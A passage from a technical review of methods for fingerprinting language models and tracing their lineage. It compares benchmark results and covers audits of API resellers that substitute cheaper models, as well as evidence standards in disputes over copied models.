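| TRAP | 0.712 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 22.7 | 82.0 |
| HuRef | 0.994 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94.3 | 99.2 |

HuRef uses the suspect model's weights. It combines the matrices inside each layer into quantities that stay the same if someone merely reorders the model's internal parts. The other four methods use only the suspect model's outputs.

SEF, which averages the embeddings of a model's responses, has an accuracy of 87.9%, but high accuracy is easy to reach because most pairs are unrelated. No family has more than two of the 13 sources, so a method that always answered "no" would be right on at least 11/13 of the pairs, or 84.6%. Using the actual number of suspects in each family raises that minimum to 85.6%. SEF gets about 45 more of the 1,937 pairs right than always answering "no" would. LLMmap and TRAP are less accurate than always answering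 "no", although TRAP has the highest AUC of the four methods.

SEF's AUC and TPR together show that its true pairs fall into two very different groups. About 28% score above nearly every false pair, which contributes about 0.28 to the AUC of 0.581. The other 72% contribute the remaining 0.30, so a pair in this group scores higher than a random false pair only about 42% of the time. By SEF's measure, most derivatives are therefore slightly less similar to their source than an unrelated model is.

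Base models account for much of this. SEF's AUC was 0.323 with base Mistral as the source and 0.751 with the instruction-tuned version. Most suspects answer like chat assistants, but a base model does not, whatever its family. Shao and colleagues add that base models give more random and varied responses, which makes any fingerprint noisier.

### Which modifications hide a model's origin

The results also differ by the type of modification. HuRef has no scores in the last two rows because changing a model's configuration does not change its weights.

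| AUC | SEF | LLMmap | Model Equality Testing | TRAP | HuRef |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning | 0.542 | 0.535 | 0.505 | 0.619 | 0.984 |
| LoRA and similar | 0.532 | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.661 | 1.000 |
| Quantization | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.589 | 0.743 | 1.000 |
| Merging | 0.578 | 0.579 | 0.568 | 0.670 | 0.985 |
| Distillation | 0.516 | 0.515 | 0.561 | 0.567 | 1.000 |
| Role-playing prompt | 0.631 | 0.677 | 0.719 | 0.762 | – |
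| Document retrieval | 0.568 | 0.696 | 0.699 | 0.697 | – |

SEF performs close to chance for every change to the weights. Its score of 0.534 for quantization is surprising, because rounding the weights should change a model's answers much less than the benchmark's system prompt telling it to play Elon Musk. The quantized models may have received their prompts in a different format from the source model. That could explain the low score, which would then be weak evidence about quantization itself.

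Weight-based methods also make occasional errors on fine-tuned and merged models. *SELF*, one such method published in 2025, reached an AUC of 0.986 on LeaFBench's 65 sets of weights and identified 97.9% of true pairs at a 1% false positive rate. Its main failure was dot-v2.7, a merged model that contains only a small proportion of TinyLlama's weights. The other methods in the comparison also missed it. This is partly a problem of definition, because Shao and colleagues call a model derived if it inherits a "substantial portion" of another's parameters, and a merged model can inherit an arbitrarily small portion.

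### How many accusations would be right

A model's owner who searches for unlicensed copies will test many unrelated models for each derivative. Suppose 10 of 1,000 suspects are derivatives. At a 1% false positive rate, SEF detects 28.2% of derivatives, so it would flag about three of the 10, along with about ten of the 990 unrelated models. About ten of the 13 flagged models would therefore be false positives.

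HuRef would catch nine of the ten derivatives at the same false positive rate, but it would also flag ten unrelated models, so about half of its accusations would still be wrong. A more accurate method helps mainly because it allows a higher threshold without losing many related pairs. For nine in ten of SEF's accusations to be right, it would have to flag no more than about one in 3,000 unrelated models while still catching three derivatives. LeaFBench can't measure a rate that low because it has fewer than 1,700 unrelated pairs, many of which involve the same few models.

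An owner also has to choose the threshold using known relatives, and other relatives may behave differently. Chen (2026), in *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, tested this using the number of tokens that an API reports for each prompt. If two models split text into tokens in the same way, their counts should differ by the same amount for every text. Chen sent 30 texts to both models in a pair and scored the pair by the share of texts whose counts differed by the most common amount.

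Chen set the threshold at 0.725 using 12 pairs of models. Models from the same family scored at least 0.79 and unrelated models at most 0.53, so the method classified all 12 pairs correctly. Chen then tested 12 new pairs, but six gave no usable result because the API left out the counts or refused requests. The method missed two of the four usable pairs from the same family. One was a pair of dated releases of DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro, which scored 0.43, although other releases of the same two models had passed with 0.79. Four pairs are too few to estimate an error rate, but the misses show how a threshold can fail when a family's newer members differ in a way that its older ones did not.

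### Measuring how responses change

Two newer methods compare how a model's responses change when the query changes slightly. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ZeroPrint, which uses an estimate of the model's Jacobian as its fingerprint. The Jacobian is a table in which each entry measures how quickly one coordinate of the response embedding changes as one coordinate of the query embedding changes.

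ZeroPrint starts with two requests to complete a piece of code. For each one, it makes four variants by replacing some words with similar ones. It sends each of the ten queries 20 times and averages the embeddings of the responses. For variant j of a query, let Δx_j be the change in the query's embedding and Δy_j the change in the average response embedding. ZeroPrint then looks for the matrix J that makes this sum as small as possible:

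‖Δy_1 − J Δx_1‖² + … + ‖Δy_4 − J Δx_4‖² + α‖J‖²

Suppose the embeddings are single numbers instead of vectors, and there are only two variants, which change the query by 1 and 2 and the response by 2 and 4. J is 2 without the last term, and 10/6, or about 1.67, with the term included and α equal to 1. The last term favours small slopes. ZeroPrint needs this term because its embeddings have 768 numbers, so J has about 590,000 entries, and four variants can't determine them all. ZeroPrint averages the matrices from the two requests and scores two models by the correlation between their matrices.

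The argument for using slopes comes from Fisher information, which measures how precisely an observation can reveal an unknown quantity. The paper proves, under an approximation, that for one artificial neuron with a single weight, the slope carries at least four times as much information about the weight as the output does. This is weak evidence for a claim about language models. The proof assumes that the observer sees the exact slope, whereas ZeroPrint has to estimate it from responses. An estimate can't contain more information than the responses it comes from, so any improvement must come from comparing those responses better.

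On LeaFBench, ZeroPrint had an AUC of 0.720 and caught 36.6% of true pairs at a 1% false positive rate. Its AUC was well above SEF's but effectively tied with TRAP's 0.712, given how much TRAP's result varied between runs. ZeroPrint's AUC fell to 0.607 when it sent each query once instead of 20 times. Using 14 variants per request instead of four raised the AUC to 0.778 but required 600 responses instead of 200.

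SetPrint, by Han and colleagues, leaves out the slopes and compares the changes directly. It takes the first 20 words of four coding tasks and makes four variants of each by swapping neighbouring letters in five words. With ten responses to each query, it also uses 200 responses per model. For each of the 16 variants, it subtracts the average embedding of the responses to the original query from the average for the variant, then scales the difference to length 1. If r_i is the resulting change for variant i and r̄ is the model's average change, the score for a source S and a suspect T is

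score = (1/16) × the sum of (r_i − r̄ for S) · (r_i − r̄ for T)

An example with two variants shows what this measures. Suppose the source's changes are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Its average change is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). Three suspects would get these scores:

| Suspect's changes | Average cosine with the source | SetPrint score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 |
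| (0, 1) and (1, 0) | 0 | −0.5 |
| (0.71, 0.71) both times | 0.71 | 0 |

The suspect in the middle row makes the same two changes as the source, but in response to the wrong variants. A method that compared the two sets regardless of order would score it as a perfect match. The suspect in the last row changes the same way for every variant, so its fairly high cosine reflects only a general tendency, which SetPrint ignores.

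SetPrint's AUC on LeaFBench was 0.776, and it detected 40.3% of true pairs at a 1% false positive rate. Without the step that subtracts the average change, these figures fell to 0.755 and 33.3%. When Han and colleagues shuffled the suspect's 16 changes at random, the AUC dropped to chance level (0.494), but when they shuffled only among the four variants of the same task, it was still 0.746. Most of the evidence therefore doesn't depend on which letters SetPrint swapped. All four changes for a task involve subtracting the same average response to the original query, so part of the score may come from similarity between the two models' normal answers.

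With 200 responses per model, SetPrint does better than ZeroPrint on both measures, although ZeroPrint reached a similar AUC with 600 responses. In the example with 1,000 suspects, SetPrint would find four of the ten derivatives instead of three, again with about ten false accusations.

### Training for lineage, and shared mistakes

Training a classifier to name models can push it to exaggerate the differences between a model and its fine-tuned versions. *DuFFin*, by Yan, Tang and colleagues (2025), instead trains an encoder on families of models, aiming to place a model's fingerprint close to those of its derivatives and far from those of unrelated models. This resembles the contrastive loss in LLMmap, except that a fine-tuned version counts as the same model.

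DuFFin adds a fingerprint based on knowledge. It records each model's short answers to questions in several subjects and counts how many differ between the two models. If the source answers A, C, B, D and the suspect answers A, C, D, D, they differ on one question out of four. The two fingerprints complement each other because fine-tuning can change a model's style without changing many of its factual answers. Shao and colleagues describe DuFFin in their survey but did not run it on LeaFBench, and neither did the papers on ZeroPrint and SetPrint, so there is no direct comparison. The performance of an encoder of this kind also depends on which modifications were in its training data.

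Stemma, a method by Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) that shares only its name with Krishna and Jain's study, relies on a model's mistakes because most capable models share the same right answers. It searches 3,000 multiple-choice questions for 40 that the source model gets wrong in a distinctive way. The source must prefer one wrong option by a clear margin and keep choosing it when the options are reordered, while an unrelated model must rarely choose it. Stemma then asks the suspect model the 40 questions, each with the options in four different orders, and counts how often the suspect chooses the same wrong option as the source.

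On the researchers' own benchmark of 770 pairs, Stemma reached an AUC of 0.967 and detected 87.8% of true pairs at a 1% false positive rate. ZeroPrint reached 0.617 and 19.4% on the same pairs. Stemma has no score on LeaFBench. It requires the source model's probabilities for each option, so it suits an owner who is testing for copies of their model.

Prompt format had a large effect in the same experiments. Base models received plain text, while many suspects received the special markers that chat models expect. When every model received plain text, the AUC of an older method, which checks how often two models choose the same next word, rose from 0.556 to 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965. The same mismatch could explain some of the failures on LeaFBench's base models. A commercial API usually adds the chat markers itself, so an auditor often can't remove the mismatch by sending the suspect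 plain text.

### Similar outputs without shared weights

Unrelated models can produce similar outputs because they were trained on the same data, so even a perfect measure of output similarity would be an imperfect test of lineage. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned two base models from different developers, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on UltraChat, whose dialogues came from ChatGPT. A detector's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, where chance is 50%.

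They also ran the reverse experiment, fine-tuning one copy of the base model Qwen2.5 7B on answers by the instruction-tuned Llama and another copy on answers by the instruction-tuned Gemma. A detector could tell the two fine-tuned copies apart 98.9% of the time, almost as often as it could tell the instruction-tuned Llama and Gemma apart (99.9%).

| Starting weights | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy in telling the two apart (%) |
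| --- | --- | --- |
| Different | Same | 59.8 |
| Same | Different | 98.9 |

A lineage test based on similar outputs would wrongly link the Llama and Gemma models, which share no weights, and wrongly separate the two copies of Qwen, which started from identical weights. In these experiments, the last round of training shaped the text far more than the starting weights did. The Llama and Gemma models were still slightly distinguishable, so some trace of the original models, or of how they learned from the data, remained in their text. Pooling many responses could make that trace useful for telling the two models apart, but it would not by itself reveal which base model each one came from.

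This may also explain why output-only methods do so badly on LeaFBench's distilled models. Shao and colleagues label each one by the model whose weights it started from, in line with their definition of a derivative. One suspect, for example, is a Mistral 7B that learned from a Qwen model, which had itself learned from DeepSeek's R1, and they label it a Mistral. Four of the seven distilled suspects have R1 in their names, and they come from four different families. If they learned to write like R1, their outputs would have become less like those of their own sources and more like each other's. HuRef, which doesn't use the text, identified the origin of the distilled models perfectly.

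The opposite error, identifying a distilled model as a descendant of its teacher, is harder to measure with LeaFBench. R1 is not one of the 13 sources, so a method has little chance to make this error on models distilled from R1. An owner searching for copies will often encounter distilled models, since many developers train on the answers of popular models. Methods that compare changes or mistakes may also make this error, because a student can learn its teacher's responses to odd queries and its wrong answers along with its style. A proper test would include suspects that started from other weights and were trained on the source's answers, and would count every match between them and the source as a false positive.

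## What fingerprints are used for and what a match proves

People use fingerprints to check which model an API serves, to trace a text or log to its source, and to investigate whether a developer copied someone else's model. These uses differ in the candidate models, the evidence and the consequences of a mistake, so a match that justifies a refund may be too weak for a lawsuit.

### Checking which model an API serves

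A customer checking whether an API serves the advertised model has the easiest task. They may need to test for only that model, and they can send any prompt repeatedly to both the API and the developer's official service to compare the responses. A false alarm damages an honest seller's reputation, while a missed substitution costs the customer money and can spoil their work. Zhang and colleagues found that 187 research papers had used a total of 17 unofficial resellers, so some of those papers may report results for the wrong model.

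Model Equality Testing comes from Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*. It is a two-sample test, so the customer collects several completions of each prompt from a trusted copy of the model and the same number from the API. The similarity of two completions is the number of positions where they have the same token, or the same character if the API returns only text. The test then computes

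average similarity within the reference set + average similarity within the API set − 2 × average similarity between the sets

Suppose the reference model completes a prompt with "red cat" half the time and "red dog" the other half, while the API always returns "red cat". Two reference completions share 1.5 words on average, two API completions share 2, and a reference completion and an API completion share 1.5. The result is 1.5 + 2 − 2 × 1.5 = 0.5. It would be 0 if the API also returned each completion half the time.

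With few samples, even an honest API rarely gives a result of exactly 0. To see how large the result gets by chance, the customer can pool the completions, split them at random into two new sets and repeat the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give a result at least as large as the real one. If the customer rejects the API only when the p-value is below 5%, they will wrongly reject an honest API about 5% of the time, provided that its output distribution is exactly the same as the reference's.

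With 25 prompts and an average of ten completions per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of detecting a quantized or watermarked model. It always detected swaps between different models, except for some within the Llama family. For example, it detected a swap of Llama 3.1 8B for 70B 75% of the time.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested whether 31 endpoints from nine companies selling access to Meta's Llama models matched Meta's weights, and 11 did not. The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B were about as far from those of Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo's were. Perplexity's completions still resembled Llama's but varied less, which a different sampling setting could explain. A large distance therefore doesn't show that the seller swapped the model.

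Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied a subtler way to cut costs, in which the seller runs the right model but rounds its weights to 8 bits. They trained detectors like Sun and colleagues' on 10,000 texts from each version of four models. Across two kinds of rounding and four encoders, accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, where guessing gives 50%. A detector can therefore identify models very well but be unable to tell whether a customer is getting the full-precision version.

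Model Equality Testing did better on large models. But when only one answer in five came from the rounded version, it detected the substitution about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag an honest seller. On smaller models, it detected fewer than 20% of substitutions even when every answer came from the rounded version. This is far below the 77.4% above, perhaps partly because that figure also covers coarser rounding and watermarks.

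Cai and colleagues consider token log probabilities stronger evidence, since even slight changes to the weights alter them. But the seller must supply them, and the customer must run the real model for comparison, which is impossible for a closed model such as GPT-5. The strongest option is for the seller to run the model on secure hardware that certifies which code and weights it loaded. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, this lowered throughput by less than 3%, so the main obstacle is persuading sellers to adopt it.

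### Audits with one-word answers

Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, verifies models with trivial questions much like those in Parikh's experiment. Bruckner queried 165 models through OpenRouter, a marketplace that forwards requests to many providers. The ten tasks, such as naming a random number, colour or city, each came in four languages. Each model usually answered every question 30 times, and collecting all the answers cost $34.44.

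To compare two models' answers to a question, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD = H(average of p and q) − [H(p) + H(q)] / 2

Here p and q are the two models' answer frequencies and H is entropy in bits, which is 0 for a model that always gives the same answer. Suppose one model calls heads half the time and another always calls heads. Their average is 75% heads, which has an entropy of 0.81, so the divergence is 0.81 − (1 + 0)/2 = 0.31. The divergence ranges from 0 for identical frequencies to 1 for models with no answers in common.

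Bruckner split each model's answers in half, using one half as the stored fingerprint and the other as the suspect. With all 40 combinations of task and language, the method rejected 7.3% of true claims and accepted 7.3% of false ones, at the threshold where the two error rates are equal. With 16 combinations, or 240 one-word answers, both rates were 9.5%. Such an audit costs a few cents at most.

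That test is favourable because both halves came from the same mix of providers over the same period. When the reference and the suspect came from different providers of the same model, the AUC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. In ten of 34 such comparisons, the two providers were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner overstates this as a bigger difference than two distinct models typically show, since 95% of pairs of different models are further apart than that cutoff. He reports these cases as deviations, not fraud, because updates, quantization or caching could cause them.

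Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use similar questions but give the model a fixed list of answers to choose from. Their audit sends 250 requests, spread over five questions. It computes a p-value for each question and merges the five with the Cauchy combination test. In its standard form with equal weights, this test averages tan[π(0.5 − p)] over the questions and converts the average, T, back into a p-value:

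combined p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

If four questions give p-values of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001, the combined value is 0.005. A simple average would be 0.4 and would hide the one question that separates the endpoints.

Miao and colleagues report high detection rates across all 240 substitutions among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their method can also estimate what share of requests a seller diverts to a known substitute. Suppose the seller diverts requests at random, and the official model answers "blue" 60% of the time, the substitute 10% and the seller's endpoint 50%. The substitute then handles (0.6 − 0.5)/(0.6 − 0.1), or 20%, of the requests.

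A hidden system prompt could also lower "blue" to 50%. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings alone can make their test reject an endpoint that runs the right model. The p-value therefore measures how strong the evidence is that two endpoints differ, whatever the cause.

### Audits with half-known facts

In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) look for behaviour that changes less with the settings. Knowledge-boundary fingerprinting, or KBF, relies on obscure numerical facts, such as the length of a minor river. Most models know common facts, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. KBF uses questions between these extremes, to which a model keeps giving the same answer, often a wrong one, while other models tend to answer differently.

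KBF has the official model propose such questions, then asks them again under different settings and keeps only those with consistent answers. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, it kept 224. On a further pass, the official model contradicted about three of its stored answers, or 1.3%. Since so few errors could be luck, KBF uses the highest error rate still plausible at 99% confidence, about 4.4% here. At that rate, an honest endpoint would average about ten mismatches.

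KBF rejects an endpoint if there is less than a 5% chance that this rate would produce at least as many mismatches as the endpoint had. Here, the cutoff is about 16 mismatches. One reseller's Sonnet 4.6 endpoint failed with a mismatch rate of 13.4%, or about 30 mismatches. Another passed with 5.4%, or about 12. The calculation assumes that errors on different questions are independent.

In tests on 16 models, KBF caught all 155 substitutions in which the replacement model was in the same price tier or a cheaper one. It wrongly rejected none of the 16 endpoints that served the model they claimed to, and none of 28 more in a later test that included newer models. With no errors in 44 trials, the false positive rate could still be as high as 6.6% at 95% confidence. An audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67.

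Fang and colleagues then compared KBF with other methods, including IRIS, which uses biases in a model's random choices. They tested five models under six configurations that varied the role prompt, the temperature and the use of document retrieval.

| Method | Honest endpoints flagged (of 30) | Substitutions caught (of 60) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| KBF | 0 | 60 |
| IRIS | 6 | 48 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
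| ZeroPrint | 23 | 45 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 60 |

Model Equality Testing flagged 89 of the 90 endpoints, so its results in this test were almost useless for telling which endpoints had substituted a different model. Most of the flags were still correct in the sense that the output distribution had changed, since a role prompt does change it. KBF's developers made the comparison and adapted the other methods to the task themselves. Even so, it suggests that an auditor who doesn't know a seller's settings should not treat a failed equality test as evidence of a different model.

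### How many resellers are cheating?

Zhang and colleagues used LLMmap to audit 24 reseller endpoints, and 11 matched a different model from the one advertised. How many of those 11 were real substitutions depends on LLMmap's false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues checked their method on six endpoints they built themselves, three honest and three with a substitute, and LLMmap wrongly flagged the honest ones 3% of the time. At that rate, fewer than one of the 24 endpoints would be flagged by mistake. But in a test by Fang and colleagues without the added configurations, LLMmap flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints, and at that rate seven or eight of the 24 would be flagged by mistake. The true number of substitutions could therefore be anywhere from a few to about 11, not counting any that LLMmap missed.

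Benchmark scores cast doubt on the most striking matches. The two GPT-5 endpoints that resembled GLM-4-9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on competition mathematics. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score nearly as well as the claimed model on standard tests. But they also ran Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, and it scored just 3.33% on the same mathematics test. The endpoints seem more likely to have been running an unusually configured GPT-5, or another strong model missing from the database, than GLM-4-9B.

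All three resellers' endpoints for Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the advertised model, but they answered about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 83.8% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. If so, the fingerprint identified the model correctly, but customers still didn't get what they had paid for. A buyer should therefore test performance as well as identity.

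Fang and colleagues used KBF to audit 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms. It flagged seven, six of which were advertised as Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold. At a 5% false positive rate, 28 honest endpoints should produce at most one or two flags, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Seven platforms also offered Claude Opus 4.6 at two prices, and KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them but the more expensive version on only one. This pattern is consistent with platforms substituting a different model, but settings that cost less to run could also produce it.

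### Tracing a text or a log

A company with logs from an AI service usually has a short list of models the service might use and many responses that a method such as READER can combine. If the company uses the result to decide which supplier to question, a mistake does little harm.

Someone tracing an anonymous article has only one text, usually without its prompt. The author could be a person, any public model, a private model that no database contains, or a person and a model together. Ordinary paraphrasing can also hide much of the evidence. If a teacher or an employer acts on the result, a mistake can harm an innocent person. A detector's probability isn't enough to justify acting on it, because it depends on the list of candidates.

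*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that doesn't need such a list. It relies on the order of a model's training data, because recent examples leave slightly stronger traces in the model than early ones. Developers normally shuffle the data, so anything unconnected with that training run should correlate with the order only by chance.

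Suppose a developer checks four examples from its randomly shuffled training data, and a suspect model assigns them probabilities that rise in the order of training. Four examples can be ordered in 24 ways, so the chance of this for an unconnected model is 1 in 24, or about 4%. With hundreds of thousands of examples, even a faint correlation between probability and training order can give a tiny p-value. The false positive rate follows from the random shuffle, so the developer doesn't have to estimate it from other models.

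To test a text, the developer repeats the last part of the model's training several times, with the data in a new order each time. If the text is clearly more probable under the original model than under these copies, it probably came from the original or one of its derivatives. For very small models, 320 tokens of text gave p-values below 0.001.

For OLMo 2 7B, a much larger open model, 640 tokens gave a median p-value of 0.0014, but a quarter of the trials gave 0.06 or more, which would fail even a 5% threshold. The researchers had only two reshuffled copies for comparison, which made the results volatile. Another version of the test avoids retraining by looking for phrases from the training data, but it needs several hundred thousand tokens. Kuditipudi and colleagues accept that this version can't trace a short social media post and suggest using it to estimate how much of a platform's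 text comes from a particular model.

### Disputes over copied models

A dispute over copying involves one source model and one suspect, but a fair test also needs unrelated models for comparison. Outsiders can compare the weights if both developers have published them, but otherwise they have only the suspect's outputs. A false accusation can ruin a developer's reputation or lead to a lawsuit, so this use of fingerprints requires the strongest evidence.

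Shao and colleagues credit fingerprinting with revealing that a student group at Stanford had plagiarized MiniCPM, an open model. They also mention several studies from 2025 that suggested a well-known open mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token, may have been developed from Qwen2.5.

The evidence in the Qwen2.5 dispute came from model weights. One study used PDF, a method that compares how much the values in the attention matrices (the parts that relate tokens to each other) vary from layer to layer. Another looked for a mathematical transformation connecting the two models' weights and calculated a p-value. PDF was almost perfect on LeaFBench, but the benchmark's base models are all conventional, so PDF's error rate for mixture-of-experts models is less certain. Shao and colleagues present the claim of descent as a suspicion, so the weight comparisons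 that raised the dispute did not settle it.

Text fingerprints can raise similar suspicions. In Bruckner's data, the one-word answers of Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, were at a distance of 0.141 from those of Qwen3-235B, an open model. That is about the median distance between two halves of the same model's answers (0.140) and well below the median between different models (0.463). But the same fingerprint failed to link Nemotron Super 49B v1.5 to Llama 3.3, even though Nvidia documents that Nemotron descends from it. Nemotron's answers were closer to Qwen's than to those of any Llama model.

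Training records can provide better evidence. When Kuditipudi and colleagues applied their training-order test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of Pythia and OLMo models, the p-value was at most about 1 in 100 million for all but six. The three weakest results came from models that predicted ordinary text much worse than their originals did. The test works best with token probabilities, but the developer can estimate these from the suspect model's text.

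The test also cast doubt on the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model that researchers use to study training. Its developers state that they trained it on the deduplicated data, but its behaviour follows the order of the version with duplicates (p = 10^−60).

A very small p-value shows that the suspect model is connected with the training run, but not how. A model trained on the source's answers also depends on that run, so the result alone doesn't prove that someone copied the weights.

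### From a match to an accusation

An accusation of copying usually starts from similar outputs, but it needs much more evidence. For example, Palmyra X5's one-word answers resemble Qwen's. To judge how unusual this is, an auditor needs to know how often independent models are equally similar, preferably models of the same age with similar training data. The auditor should also choose the similarity threshold and state its false positive rate before testing the suspected model.

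Bruckner compared all 13,530 pairs among 165 models, and a search that large can produce false matches even with a strict threshold. An auditor can avoid this problem by collecting new answers and testing only the suspected pair.

If the resemblance persists, the suspect could be the same model, a close relative, or a model trained on similar answers. The auditor should include close relatives and models trained on similar answers in the comparison, and collect the source's answers under several system prompts and sampling settings. A second method that depends on different behaviour, such as errors about obscure facts, would add more evidence than extra answers to the same questions. The lack of a match doesn't rule out the suspect, because operators can deliberately alter outputs to defeat identification, as Shao and colleagues note.

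A customer in a dispute with a reseller may not need to identify the substitute model. If the contract specifies the model and its settings, showing that the endpoint doesn't provide them may be enough for a refund.

Sun and colleagues' experiment with Llama and Gemma showed that similar text can't prove two models share weights. The auditor needs to compare the weights or use records such as the training order. If the suspect's weights are secret, a neutral expert could examine them without publishing them. The expert would still need independent models for comparison and a stated error rate, since weight-based methods also produce errors.

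Shared weights don't prove unauthorized copying, because many developers publish weights for others to build on. Whether the suspect's developer broke the rules depends on the licence. Meta's terms for Llama 3, for example, require products that use it to display "Built with Meta Llama 3", so a developer could break them by leaving out the credit. Similarity also doesn't show which model was copied from the other, or whether both descend from a third. Dated checkpoints and training logs can help establish which model was copied.

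If the complaint is about distillation, the two models may share no weights. The source model's developer would need records showing that the other company collected its model's answers, along with terms of service that prohibited training on them. A text fingerprint can suggest which accounts to investigate, but it can't show how the answers reached the other company, which may have used a public dataset that someone else compiled.
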